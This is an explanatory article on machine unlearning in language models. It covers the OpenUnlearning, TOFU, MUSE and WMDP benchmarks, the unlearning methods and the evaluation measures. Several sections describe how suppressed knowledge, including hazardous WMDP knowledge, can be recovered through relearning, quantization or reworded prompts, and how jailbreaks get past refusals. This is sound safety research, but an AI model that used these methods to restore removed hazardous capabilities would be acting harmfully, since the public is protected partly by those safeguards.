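# Machine unlearning for safety and privacy in the work of Andrew McCallum's collaborators, and its limits

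## Who did the work, and why they want knowledge removed from models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This is hard to do in a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and what the model learns from one document is spread over many of them. A hospital can find a patient's record in a database and delete it, but nobody can look up that patient in a model's weights. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang wrote about the problem in 2015, and European and Californian privacy law then drew more researchers to it. At first they worked mostly on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later on chatbots.

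### The papers and their authors

Andrew McCallum, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), is one of seven authors of *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which is both a paper and a software library. His co-authors are Vineeth Dorna, Anmol Mekala and Wenlong Zhao, also at UMass, and Zachary Lipton, Zico Kolter and Pratyush Maini of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Maini also has a post at the company DatologyAI. The library puts unlearning methods, benchmarks (standard tests) and evaluation measures into one code base, so that a researcher can run a method against several benchmarks without rewriting it. The team released the code in March 2025 and published the paper in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The library grew from nine unlearning methods in the preprint to thirteen in the published abstract.

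Researchers at both universities had already worked on unlearning. Maini, Lipton and Kolter, with Zhili Feng and Avi Schwarzschild, all then at CMU, had built the benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning, 2024). Mekala and Dorna, with two others at UMass and four people at Microsoft, had written *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced AltPO, a method that trains the model towards plausible substitute answers. McCallum is not an author of that paper but is thanked in it, along with Zhao and Dhruvesh Patel, for guidance and computing resources. *OpenUnlearning* therefore makes a joint argument for unlearning, and lists McCallum fourth of its seven authors.

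Some of the sharpest criticism comes from a group at CMU that shares no author with *OpenUnlearning*. Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Virginia Smith wrote *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which studies how a little further training can bring back forgotten knowledge. Hu, Wu and Smith also worked with Pratiksha Thaker and Yash Maurya on *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which bears on whether unlearning requires changing a model's weights.

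### The terms, with one invented author

Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a fictional writer in the TOFU dataset. In the dataset, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. Suppose a developer has trained a model on twenty questions and answers about her and twenty about each of 199 other fictional writers, and now wants to remove what the model learned about her.

Her twenty pairs are the *forget set*, the training data whose influence should be removed. The other 3,980 pairs are the *retain set*, whose influence should stay. A model trained on the retain set alone is the *retain model*, the standard for true forgetting. Hsiao's name does not appear in the retain model's training data. If asked what her father does, the model may well invent a job for him, as Mekala and colleagues point out, so a confident wrong answer can be a sign that unlearning worked.

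*Exact unlearning* produces the model that training without the forget set would have produced. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch without that data. *Approximate unlearning* aims to imitate that result by changing the existing model, with less computation. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, write the goal as m(f_unlearn, D) ≈ m(f_retrain, D), meaning that any measure m, on any collection of text D, should come out about the same for the unlearned model as for the retrained one.

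How strict this definition is depends on what "≈" means. A stricter version, borrowed from differential privacy, uses two numbers, ε and δ, to limit how far the two models may differ. Maini and colleagues explain that checking this would mean training many copies of a model, which is infeasible at this size, so they instead compare the unlearned model with a retain model on one well-chosen statistic. In practice, then, "behaves as if it had never seen the data" means that the two models matched on the measures researchers tested.

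Maini and colleagues made TOFU's retain model by fine-tuning an existing model (giving it a short round of further training) on the retain set only. This takes less compute than training a model from scratch, and it works because Hsiao is invented, so the existing model's training data cannot have included anything about her.

### The argument

Dorna and colleagues get through the case for unlearning in three sentences, and the earlier papers fill it in.

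The case for unlearning starts from the claim that language models memorize private, copyrighted and harmful text. Dorna and colleagues say in their conference slides that developers train on so much material that they struggle to control what a model learns. Maini and colleagues describe two possible harms. A model may recite a social security number word for word, or it may answer questions about someone who would rather it didn't. In their experiments, Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on a measure of how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduced, and 0.98 after five passes over the TOFU questions. Five passes over tidy question-answer pairs give a model much more exposure to a fact than one web page among billions would, so this result shows that models can memorize facts about a person but is weak evidence of how often they do.

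The next premise is that people demand deletion and laws require it. Lee and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and copyright suits against GitHub and OpenAI. They add that requests come in one after another, each with its own deadline, so a developer has to act on the first before knowing about the second.

Retraining a model for every such request costs too much. Maini and colleagues describe models that took millions of dollars' worth of data and computing to train. Their rule for TOFU is that the work of forgetting should grow only in proportion to the forget set, so that removing one person from a model of ChatGPT's size stays inexpensive. (They concede that strict proportion is "perhaps not optimal".) The cost argument is weaker when the person can wait, because developers train successor models anyway and could leave the disputed data out of the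 next one at little extra cost. But the old model would stay in use until then, so the argument holds for anyone who needs the data removed within weeks.

The authors conclude from these steps that developers need a change they can make after training with little compute. The argument establishes this need but gives no reason to think such a change exists. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods and judged them all ineffective.

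### The private person

The three benchmarks in *OpenUnlearning* cover three kinds of content, each with a different aim. TOFU addresses privacy. Its guiding case is a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the article may answer questions about this person correctly, and the person may want that to stop.

Maini and colleagues imitate the case with fictional authors. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write 200 biographies, each as twenty question-answer pairs. Their first attempt used a loose prompt and gave repetitive results. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, many in August, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The team then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' professions in advance and seeded the titles with words from real books. The task has three versions,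 with 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget. The researchers test the model on the retain set, real authors and general world facts to see how much unlearning damages other knowledge.

The researchers set aside famous people. They question what it would mean for a model to forget a former president or a global pop star, who appears in countless documents, and they think removal matters less for people already in the public eye. They expect people to use the right to be forgotten only for documents that are rare in the training data, and they are hopeful that a model can lose a few rare mentions without much harm to the rest.

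This is easy to defend as a choice of experiment, because the researchers know every sentence the model has seen about Hsiao Yun-Hwa and can build a retain model quickly. They could do neither for a president. It is weaker as a description of who needs protection, because people who are widely written about can still need privacy. The victim of a notorious crime may appear in thousands of articles without having chosen public life, and a senator's home address is private however famous the senator is. TOFU doesn't cover the senator's request, both because the senator is famous and because TOFU tests only whether a model can forget a whole person, not a single fact. Thaker and colleagues add that information about an individual may not be found in specific documents, and somebody with one Wikipedia article may also appear in a cousin's blog.

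It is also unclear whether facts about invented authors are easier or harder to remove than real information. They connect to nothing else in the model, which should make them easier to remove. But the model was trained on each of Hsiao's twenty answers five times, and a single article would probably affect it less.

### Books and weapons

Lee and colleagues built MUSE on the kind of subject that TOFU excludes. One forget set is a collection of BBC news articles from after August 2023, about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with another 1.6 million tokens of BBC news to retain. The other is the Harry Potter series, and its retain set is a fan-written wiki about the series. This requires a fine distinction, since the model should forget what Aunt Petunia says about the frying pan but keep common knowledge about the books, such as the list of spells.

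Lee and colleagues separate what the data's owner wants from what the company running the model wants. The owner wants the model to stop reciting the text and answering questions about its content, and wants nobody to be able to tell that the text was in the training data. They illustrate this last concern with a medical example, in which an outsider who works out that a patient's record was used to train a diagnostic model learns something about the patient's illness. The company wants the model to stay useful and to handle both large deletions and repeated ones.

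The argument for removing hazardous knowledge is different, because nobody files a request. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove a capability, regardless of whose documents the model learned it from. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. (Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions in one version; Dorna and colleagues count 3,668.) To avoid publishing a manual, the experts asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as a precursor or component of it. A good result is a low score on these questions (blind guessing gets 25%) and an unchanged score on ordinary science.

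"Forget set" is a looser term in this setting because no one knows which documents a model learned its virology from. Researchers instead train against stand-in texts on the same topics. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does this, using papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the forget set and Wikitext, a body of general text, as the retain set.

Li and colleagues prefer unlearning to the usual safeguard of training a model to refuse dangerous questions. Users can get around refusals with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Developers can also remove hazardous text from the data before training, but a user who can fine-tune the model can put that knowledge back. In their view, an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. This argument depends on the knowledge being gone from the weights.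 If it is only suppressed, unlearning is open to much the same attacks as refusal.

Li and colleagues also accept that some of this knowledge is as useful to defenders as to attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and reserve the full one for vetted researchers.

### Whether the weights have to change

A much simpler way to stop a model talking about Hsiao Yun-Hwa is to leave the model unchanged and block its answers. Dorna and colleagues dismiss approaches that catch sensitive questions as they arrive as "not practically scalable" when deletions accumulate. Mekala and colleagues explain that each request needs a new add-on, while changing the weights leaves a single model. Maini and colleagues object on principle, writing that instructing a model through its prompt provides no real privacy in the sense of the right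 to be forgotten.

Thaker and colleagues tested two simple methods. A one-line instruction to forget the authors had no effect on the TOFU model, but filtering the model's output worked far better. In the basic version of the filter, a second model checks each answer for information about anyone on a list of names. The table gives the share of forget-set questions that the system declined to answer, followed by the share of retain-set questions it answered correctly.

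| Authors to forget | GPT-4 as filter | Llama-2-7B as filter | Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | Matching the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% / 99.8% | 82.5% / 75.3% | 97% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 97.5% / 99.6% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 99% / 99% | 94% / 100% |
| 20 | 92.2% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 97% / 93% | 92% / 100% |

With ten names on its list, the plain Llama filter blocked nearly everything, including nine in ten of the questions it should have let through, as Dorna and colleagues would predict. A small classifier on top of the same model mostly fixed this, but a new one must be trained for each forget set. Name-matching did well partly because Maini and colleagues had told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question in the dataset.

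The objection that filters scale poorly has some support, and Thaker and colleagues grant that filters may get worse and slower as the list grows. But twenty names is a short list, and neither side tested thousands. Methods that change the model's weights also have trouble scaling. Lee and colleagues tested eight such methods and found that the ones best at removing memorized text struggled with large forget sets and with successive requests.

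Changing a model's weights suppressed hazardous biology knowledge more than filtering did, at least when the filter was weak. Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to judge whether each WMDP question would suit a college exam, and told the main model to answer wrongly if it would not. This filter cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU, a weight-changing method from the WMDP team, cut it to 31.2%. The filter did better on chemistry, where it cut accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3% and RMU did not change it. Neither method reduced general knowledge much.

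The objection on principle depends on who has access to the model. Thaker and colleagues assume that users reach it only through a company's interface and ask honest questions, without jailbreaks. Such users see only its answers, so controlling the answers can be enough. Thaker and colleagues add that unlearning comes too late if the company has already published the weights, because old copies will retain the data forever. These cases leave out a company that intends to publish its weights but has not yet done so. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, but the download includes any changes made to the weights.

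A filter also requires the company to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten. If the filter blocks answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa with a flat refusal, it reveals to the user that she is on that list. A retain model would not reveal this. Thaker and colleagues admit that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retain model, but argue that an ordinary user never has both models to compare.

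It is unproven, then, that the weights must change when a model sits behind a company's interface. The case for changing them is much stronger when the public will download the model, but even then the change helps only if the new weights no longer hold the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had conclusively shown that fine-tuning resists recovery better than a filter does. Hu and colleagues went further the same year and concluded that the approximate methods they tested only suppressed the model's output.

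## How a model is made to forget, and how the methods score

Most methods that change a model's weights do so through a short run of extra training. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of this training as a weighted sum of two terms. The forget term gets smaller as the model forgets the material in the forget set, and the retain term gets smaller as the model does better on the retain set. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum, called the loss. The methods below differ mainly in the forget term.

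### Four methods

Let x be a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and let f be the answer the model learned, that he is a civil engineer. The model assigned this answer probability p₀(f | x) before unlearning and now assigns it p(f | x). Let r be the right answer to a question x′ from the retain set. The ordinary training loss on an answer, ℓ(f | x) = −log p(f | x), is close to zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

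Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes this loss as large as possible on the forget set. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds normal training on the retain set:

L = −γ · ℓ(f | x) + α · ℓ(r | x′)

The constants γ and α weight the two terms, and training averages the loss over many questions. The forget term has no lowest value. However unlikely "civil engineer" has become, training can always reduce the loss by making it even less likely, and nothing in the formula indicates how likely it would be under a retain model.

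Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it goes. It adapts a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and keeps only the rejected half:

L = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log[p(f | x) / p₀(f | x)] ) + α · ℓ(r | x′)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating the forget term gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2k/(1 + k), where k = (p/p₀)^β. At the start p equals p₀, so the multiplier is 1. If each token in a twenty-token answer then becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely, and with β = 0.1 the multiplier falls to about 0.02.

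SimNPO, a variant, drops the comparison with the original model. It divides by the answer's length in tokens, |f|, and uses a constant δ in place of p₀:

L = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|f|) · log p(f | x) − δ ) + α · ℓ(r | x′)

The strength of SimNPO's push to forget depends on the average token's probability, regardless of where the model started. With β = 4.5 and δ = 0, the push falls below a tenth of its full strength once that probability drops to one half. A retain model, which never saw the data, would still guess many of an answer's words, so SimNPO may tend to stop closer to it than NPO does.

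All three losses make the old answer less likely without specifying a new one. When Mekala and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model about the father's profession, its reply began "bHs she San's his el friend". A GradDiff model, asked about another author, kept repeating "Liter". Such gibberish harms privacy as well as quality. If the model produces it only for questions about Hsiao, a user can infer that someone removed her data, just as they could from a filter's refusal. Training the model to say "I don't know" gives it a target, but that answer is far from what it would normally write, and this method also produced nonsense in these tests.

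AltPO therefore trains on plausible alternatives. Before unlearning, Mekala and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite each answer with different facts. For Hsiao's parents it offered a florist and a renowned chef, and in another version a dentist and a financial advisor. If a is one of these alternatives, the loss is

L = −(2/β) · log σ( β · log[p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − β · log[p(f | x) / p₀(f | x)] ) + α · ℓ(r | x′)

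The loss falls as the alternative answer becomes more likely than it was before unlearning and the old answer becomes less likely. The appendix to *OpenUnlearning* prints a minus sign before the first β, evidently a misprint, since training would then make the alternative less likely too. The team samples five alternatives per question so that the model doesn't learn a single new false answer, and trains for two passes instead of ten to keep the amount of compute the same.

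A model prompted to invent alternative answers may leak what it learned in training. For example, three of the five alternatives it wrote about the parents of another author, Rajeev Majumdar, mention a painter and an author. To check whether this affected the results, Mekala and colleagues took alternatives from a Llama-2-7B that had never been trained on TOFU, and unlearning worked about as well.

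RMU changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, without regard to the wording of answers. The researcher picks one layer and a fixed random list of numbers. Training pushes the layer's output on forget-set text towards a scaled-up copy of that random list, while keeping its output on retain-set text close to what it was before. The later layers then receive noise instead of a usable representation of the forget-set text. In their runs, Dorna and colleagues let training change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

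### Forget quality

TOFU's main test of forgetting starts from a *truth ratio*. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. If the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong one is that she mainly writes romance. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the reworded correct one, with each probability adjusted for length. The ratio should be low if the model retains information about the author. The reworded answer helps detect a model that has lost the exact sentence but still assigns a higher probability to the correct fact than to the wrong ones.

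Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the retain model. They compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. *Forget quality* is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if all the ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 counts as success because the difference between the two models' ratios is then not statistically significant.

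Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and a test with less data is more likely to miss one. In Mekala and colleagues' results, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ on the 400 questions about 20 authors but 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ on the 40 questions about two authors. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result can also depend heavily on which wording of the correct answer the test uses.

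None of the four simple methods in the original TOFU paper scored above 0.01 at making Llama-2-7B forget two authors, partly because their settings were poor. When Mekala and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings, plain gradient ascent reached 0.24 on the same task, though the model lost some general performance.

On the harder task of forgetting 20 authors, or 10% of TOFU, AltPO's forget quality on Llama-2-7B was 0.74, against 0.68 for NPO and 0.00004 for GradDiff. The gap between AltPO and NPO means little, since both pass easily and their scores overlap across three runs. The two methods differ in the quality of their text. Mekala and colleagues ran each answer through a classifier that detects gibberish, then applied the statistical test used for forget quality to the classifier's scores. AltPO scored 0.92 for its match with the retain model, and NPO scored 1.5 ×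 10⁻¹³. They also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was coherent and consistent with the question, and 86% of AltPO's answers passed, compared with 20% of NPO's.

If AltPO doesn't train the model against the old answer, forget quality falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so teaching the model new answers isn't enough to displace the old one. Forget quality also falls when the number of alternative answers per question changes from five, to 0.06 with one and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues don't explain why ten would do worse than five.

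The text-quality result did not fully carry over to a newer model. On Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO's forget quality was 0.51, but its text-quality match fell to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, low enough that a test could again clearly tell its answers from a retain model's. NPO did far worse, at 3.0 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

### Eight methods on one test bed

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Besides the methods above, they included two that train the model towards answering "I don't know" (IdkNLL and IdkDPO) and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the learned words. They report 27 tuning trials per method, although the settings they list for GradDiff give only 20 combinations.

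Each method gets three scores from 0 to 1. The memorization score combines four measures of what the model still knows, reversed so that a higher score means more forgetting. The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks to measure how closely the model's behaviour matches the retain model's. The utility score covers performance on other material and the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

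| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
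| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The retain model's memorization score is only 0.31 because a model that has never encountered Hsiao can still predict much of an answer about her from the name in the question and the familiar patterns that answers follow. The target is therefore 0.31, and GradDiff goes far past it to 0.97, making answers about her much less likely than they would be in a model that never saw them. Dorna and colleagues call this over-unlearning. Membership inference usually picks out training data because the model assigns it unusually high probability, but an attacker can also look for text with unusually low probability, which is how GradDiff can forget the most and still score 0.003 on privacy.

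If privacy is left out, GradDiff moves from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The same formula gives the retain model 0.47 (the paper's appendix instead repeats that model's three-part score of 0.58), so six of the eight methods beat the model they are supposed to imitate. This ranking therefore can't measure unlearning as TOFU defines it. It makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, where a developer may not mind if outsiders can tell that knowledge of virology has been removed from the model.

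The ranking also depends on the type of average used. With an ordinary mean of the three scores, SimNPO would still lead at 0.65, but GradDiff would come second at 0.59.

### Why AltPO did so much worse here

AltPO nearly matched the retain model in its own paper but scored 0.06 on privacy in this comparison, which has the same two lead authors. The two evaluations used different models and measures. The truth ratio compares the likelihood of right and wrong answers, so it can stay normal when a model makes both less likely. Membership inference uses the likelihood of the forget-set text itself, so it can detect that change.

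The tuning also differed. Mekala and colleagues chose AltPO's settings partly by forget quality, which requires a retain model, so they could see when a run had gone too far. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memorization and utility alone. They reasoned, sensibly, that a developer who receives a deletion request has no retain model and wouldn't need unlearning if one existed. But this rule rewards every step past 0.31, and AltPO's chosen run ended at 0.63.

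Two papers from 2026 help to separate these explanations. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, followed the *OpenUnlearning* protocol on the same model, including its rule for choosing settings. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, also used TOFU and Llama-3.2-1B, but scaled memorization so that the retain model scores 1. These are the privacy scores:

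| Method | Dorna and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

All three teams used the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the differences in this table. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each run took the unlearning. GradDiff erased nearly everything in Dorna and colleagues' run, but in Kwon and colleagues' run the model still reproduced a large part of the answers it was meant to forget. The teams may also have calculated privacy somewhat differently, so tuning may not be the whole cause. The figures show that AltPO can come close to a retain model on this test bed, and that a developer without access to the retain model may miss the settings that achieve this.

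Published results differ even on whether a method forgets too much or too little. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that UNDIAL forgets too much and RMU too little on the 20-author task with Llama-3.2-1B. In Dorna and colleagues' table, RMU forgets more than the retain model and UNDIAL forgets slightly less.

### Results from 2026

Kwon and colleagues' own method, Engram, calculates the change to the weights directly from the model's internal activity, without repeated training. It takes about two minutes, while the other methods take tens of minutes. It scored 0.82 overall on their scale and 0.65 on privacy, and it trailed AltPO, NPO and SimNPO.

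At each step, ROSU, from Cai and colleagues, finds the direction that raises the loss on the forget set fastest and removes any part of it that would, to a first approximation, also change the loss on the retain set. Under the stricter protocol it scored 0.58 overall, close to the retain model's 0.61 and above RMU's 0.54 and SimNPO's 0.49. Its memorization score of 0.38 was near the retain model's 0.35, but its utility fell to 0.82.

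ROSU also depends less on a lucky choice of settings. Cai and colleagues tried seven values of the setting that controls how far each step looks ahead, and the overall score stayed between 0.56 and 0.60. The rule for choosing a value did not include privacy, and it selected the one with the worst privacy score, 0.74, when others reached 1.00.

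## How to tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

Suppose a developer has run an unlearning method on the questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and the model no longer tells users that her father is a civil engineer. The fact has been *removed* if the weights no longer hold it, so that it can return only if someone teaches it to the model again. It has been *suppressed* if the weights still hold it but the model doesn't state it when asked. The model answers ordinary questions the same way in both cases, but people may be able to recover suppressed knowledge by asking differently or altering the model. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simply rewording the questions raised scores on supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

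Researchers tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge by training the model a little more (relearning), storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), or reading its internal states (probing). Relearning needs a careful comparison, because training on Hsiao's twenty answers would teach any model about her father. Relearning suggests suppression if the unlearned model learns the answers faster than a retain model does, or if it recovers an answer that the new training text doesn't contain.

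### Testing the measures

Dorna and colleagues used this reasoning to test twelve measures of forgetting on the TOFU task, with 20 authors to forget. They checked whether each measure detects knowledge at all, which they call faithfulness, and whether its result holds when the model is altered, which they call robustness.

The faithfulness test used 60 models. Thirty learned the facts about the 20 authors, from the original answers, reworded answers or biographies. Of the thirty that did not learn these facts, some were trained only on the retain set. Others were also trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of real celebrities, so that a measure couldn't score well just by detecting the style of the text. The faithfulness score is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen model without it, so guessing would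 score 0.5.

For robustness they took about 400 models that eight methods had unlearned. They dropped any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, and any that the measure itself still classed as knowing the facts. The remaining models had passed, and the team checked whether the pass held up. In the relearning test, each unlearned model and a retain model trained for one pass over the forget set. If m is the measure's score, with higher values meaning more knowledge, then

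R = min( (m_retain after − m_retain before) / (m_unlearned after − m_unlearned before), 1 )

If the score rises by 0.2 in the retain model and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, R is 0.5. In the quantization test the team stored the weights at 4 bits each. This adds no information about the authors, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the weights held the knowledge all along:

Q = min( m_unlearned before / m_unlearned after, 1 )

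(The paper's text has the labels for "before" and "after" reversed, which would leave a rise unpenalized.)

The best measure was Extraction Strength, which finds the shortest beginning of an answer from which the model completes the rest word for word. A model that needs the first six tokens of a twenty-token answer scores about 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. Extraction Strength scored 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.95 for robustness to quantization and 0.68 for robustness to relearning. The harmonic mean of the two robustness scores is 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / (0.95 + 0.68) = 0.79, and the harmonic mean of 0.79 and 0.92 gives an overall score of 0.85.

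| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization (share of tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (overlap in wording) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
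| Membership inference, best of four | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Membership inference, worst of four | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Membership inference is good at separating models that learned the facts from models that never did, with faithfulness of up to 0.93. But its relearning scores run from 0.40 to 0.59, so many of the models that passed it regained the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them would learn them. The truth ratio, which underlies TOFU's forget quality, has the same weakness. The probability of a reworded answer holds up under relearning but is poor at detecting knowledge. Robustness alone is not enough, since a measure that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues conclude that "no metric is truly faithful or robust", and add that their stress tests are not exhaustive.

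These relearning scores depend on the models as well as the measures. Even Extraction Strength's score of 0.68 means roughly that a retain model gained two-thirds as much from the training as the unlearned models that had passed. A measure could score 1 only by passing models that relearn no faster than a retain model, and there may have been few of those among the 400.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise with 150 unlearned models and formulas that penalize a change in either direction. Extraction Strength again scored highest of the original twelve metrics, at 0.875, and membership inference again did badly under relearning, at 0.43 to 0.53. Under quantization, however, membership inference scored 0.88 to 0.94, where Dorna and colleagues had found 0.48 to 0.61. The new formula is more lenient, but on the same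 models it could raise an average score from 0.48 to at most 0.65, so the teams' models or their scaling of the scores must also have differed. Dorna and colleagues had quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where earlier work had found quantization to have the strongest effect. The relearning results are therefore stronger evidence against membership inference than the quantization results.

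### Relearning without the answer

Hu and colleagues kept the answer out of the relearning text. In one case, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, forget ten TOFU authors. One was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose invented books include "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When they asked for his second book, the model answered "Tensor Law". They then trained it briefly on question-answer pairs that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", and this time it answered "Le Petit Sultan". Nobody could guess this title, and the new training text didn't contain it, so the model must have kept it in its weights.

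The other case uses Harry Potter and Llama-2-7B. After unlearning, the model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Hu and colleagues then trained it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger".

In both cases, relearning recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after shallow unlearning and less often after deeper unlearning. On TOFU, the success rate fell when relearning continued past about 40 steps. The results for deeper unlearning could mean that the knowledge was gone or that the relearning was too weak to recover it, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

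One explanation, suggested by Hu and colleagues, is that most unlearning losses make each word of the forget set less likely but leave the associations between words in place. To test this, they trained a model on strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model no longer produced the pair. They then trained the unlearned model on the same strings cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, 17 steps of this training brought back "Mark" in every trial. With three occurrences it came back in 23% of trials, and with one it never did. Facts about a private person whom the training data mentions only once may therefore be harder to recover after unlearning, but an experiment on strings of first names is weak evidence about biographies.

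Relearning also works much better when the text is related to what the model forgot. In the same setting, English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, a list of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model, for 100 successive deletion requests covering scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%, respectively. The retain set recovered without being part of the retraining, so the model must have kept much of what it seemed to have lost. The forget set's recovery is weak evidence on its own, because the model was retrained on that material.

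At six times the learning rate, both accuracies fell to zero, and retraining raised them only to about 2%. So forgetting can be very hard to reverse if the developer accepts severe damage to the model.

### Hazardous knowledge

Dorna and colleagues experimented only with the TOFU benchmark and a one-billion-parameter model, so evidence on hazardous knowledge has to come from other teams and larger models.

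Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The 7-billion-weight model Zephyr averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a second set of runs, which trained only a small number of added weights, NPO scored 1 after unlearning and 5.08 after relearning. The original model scored 5.92. The rating rewards relevant, well-formed answers, so some of the gain may come from the model writing fluently again. After RMU, the team could easily restore multiple-choice scores but could not effectively restore sentence completions.

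Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same short round of further training on a small part of the forget set. Accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27.4 percentage points after RMU and by 30.2 after Adaptive-RMU, a variant of it. This restored nearly all the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The original model must have scored about 56%, because gradient ascent cut accuracy by 55%, to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. RMU's 48% cut was therefore about 27 percentage points.

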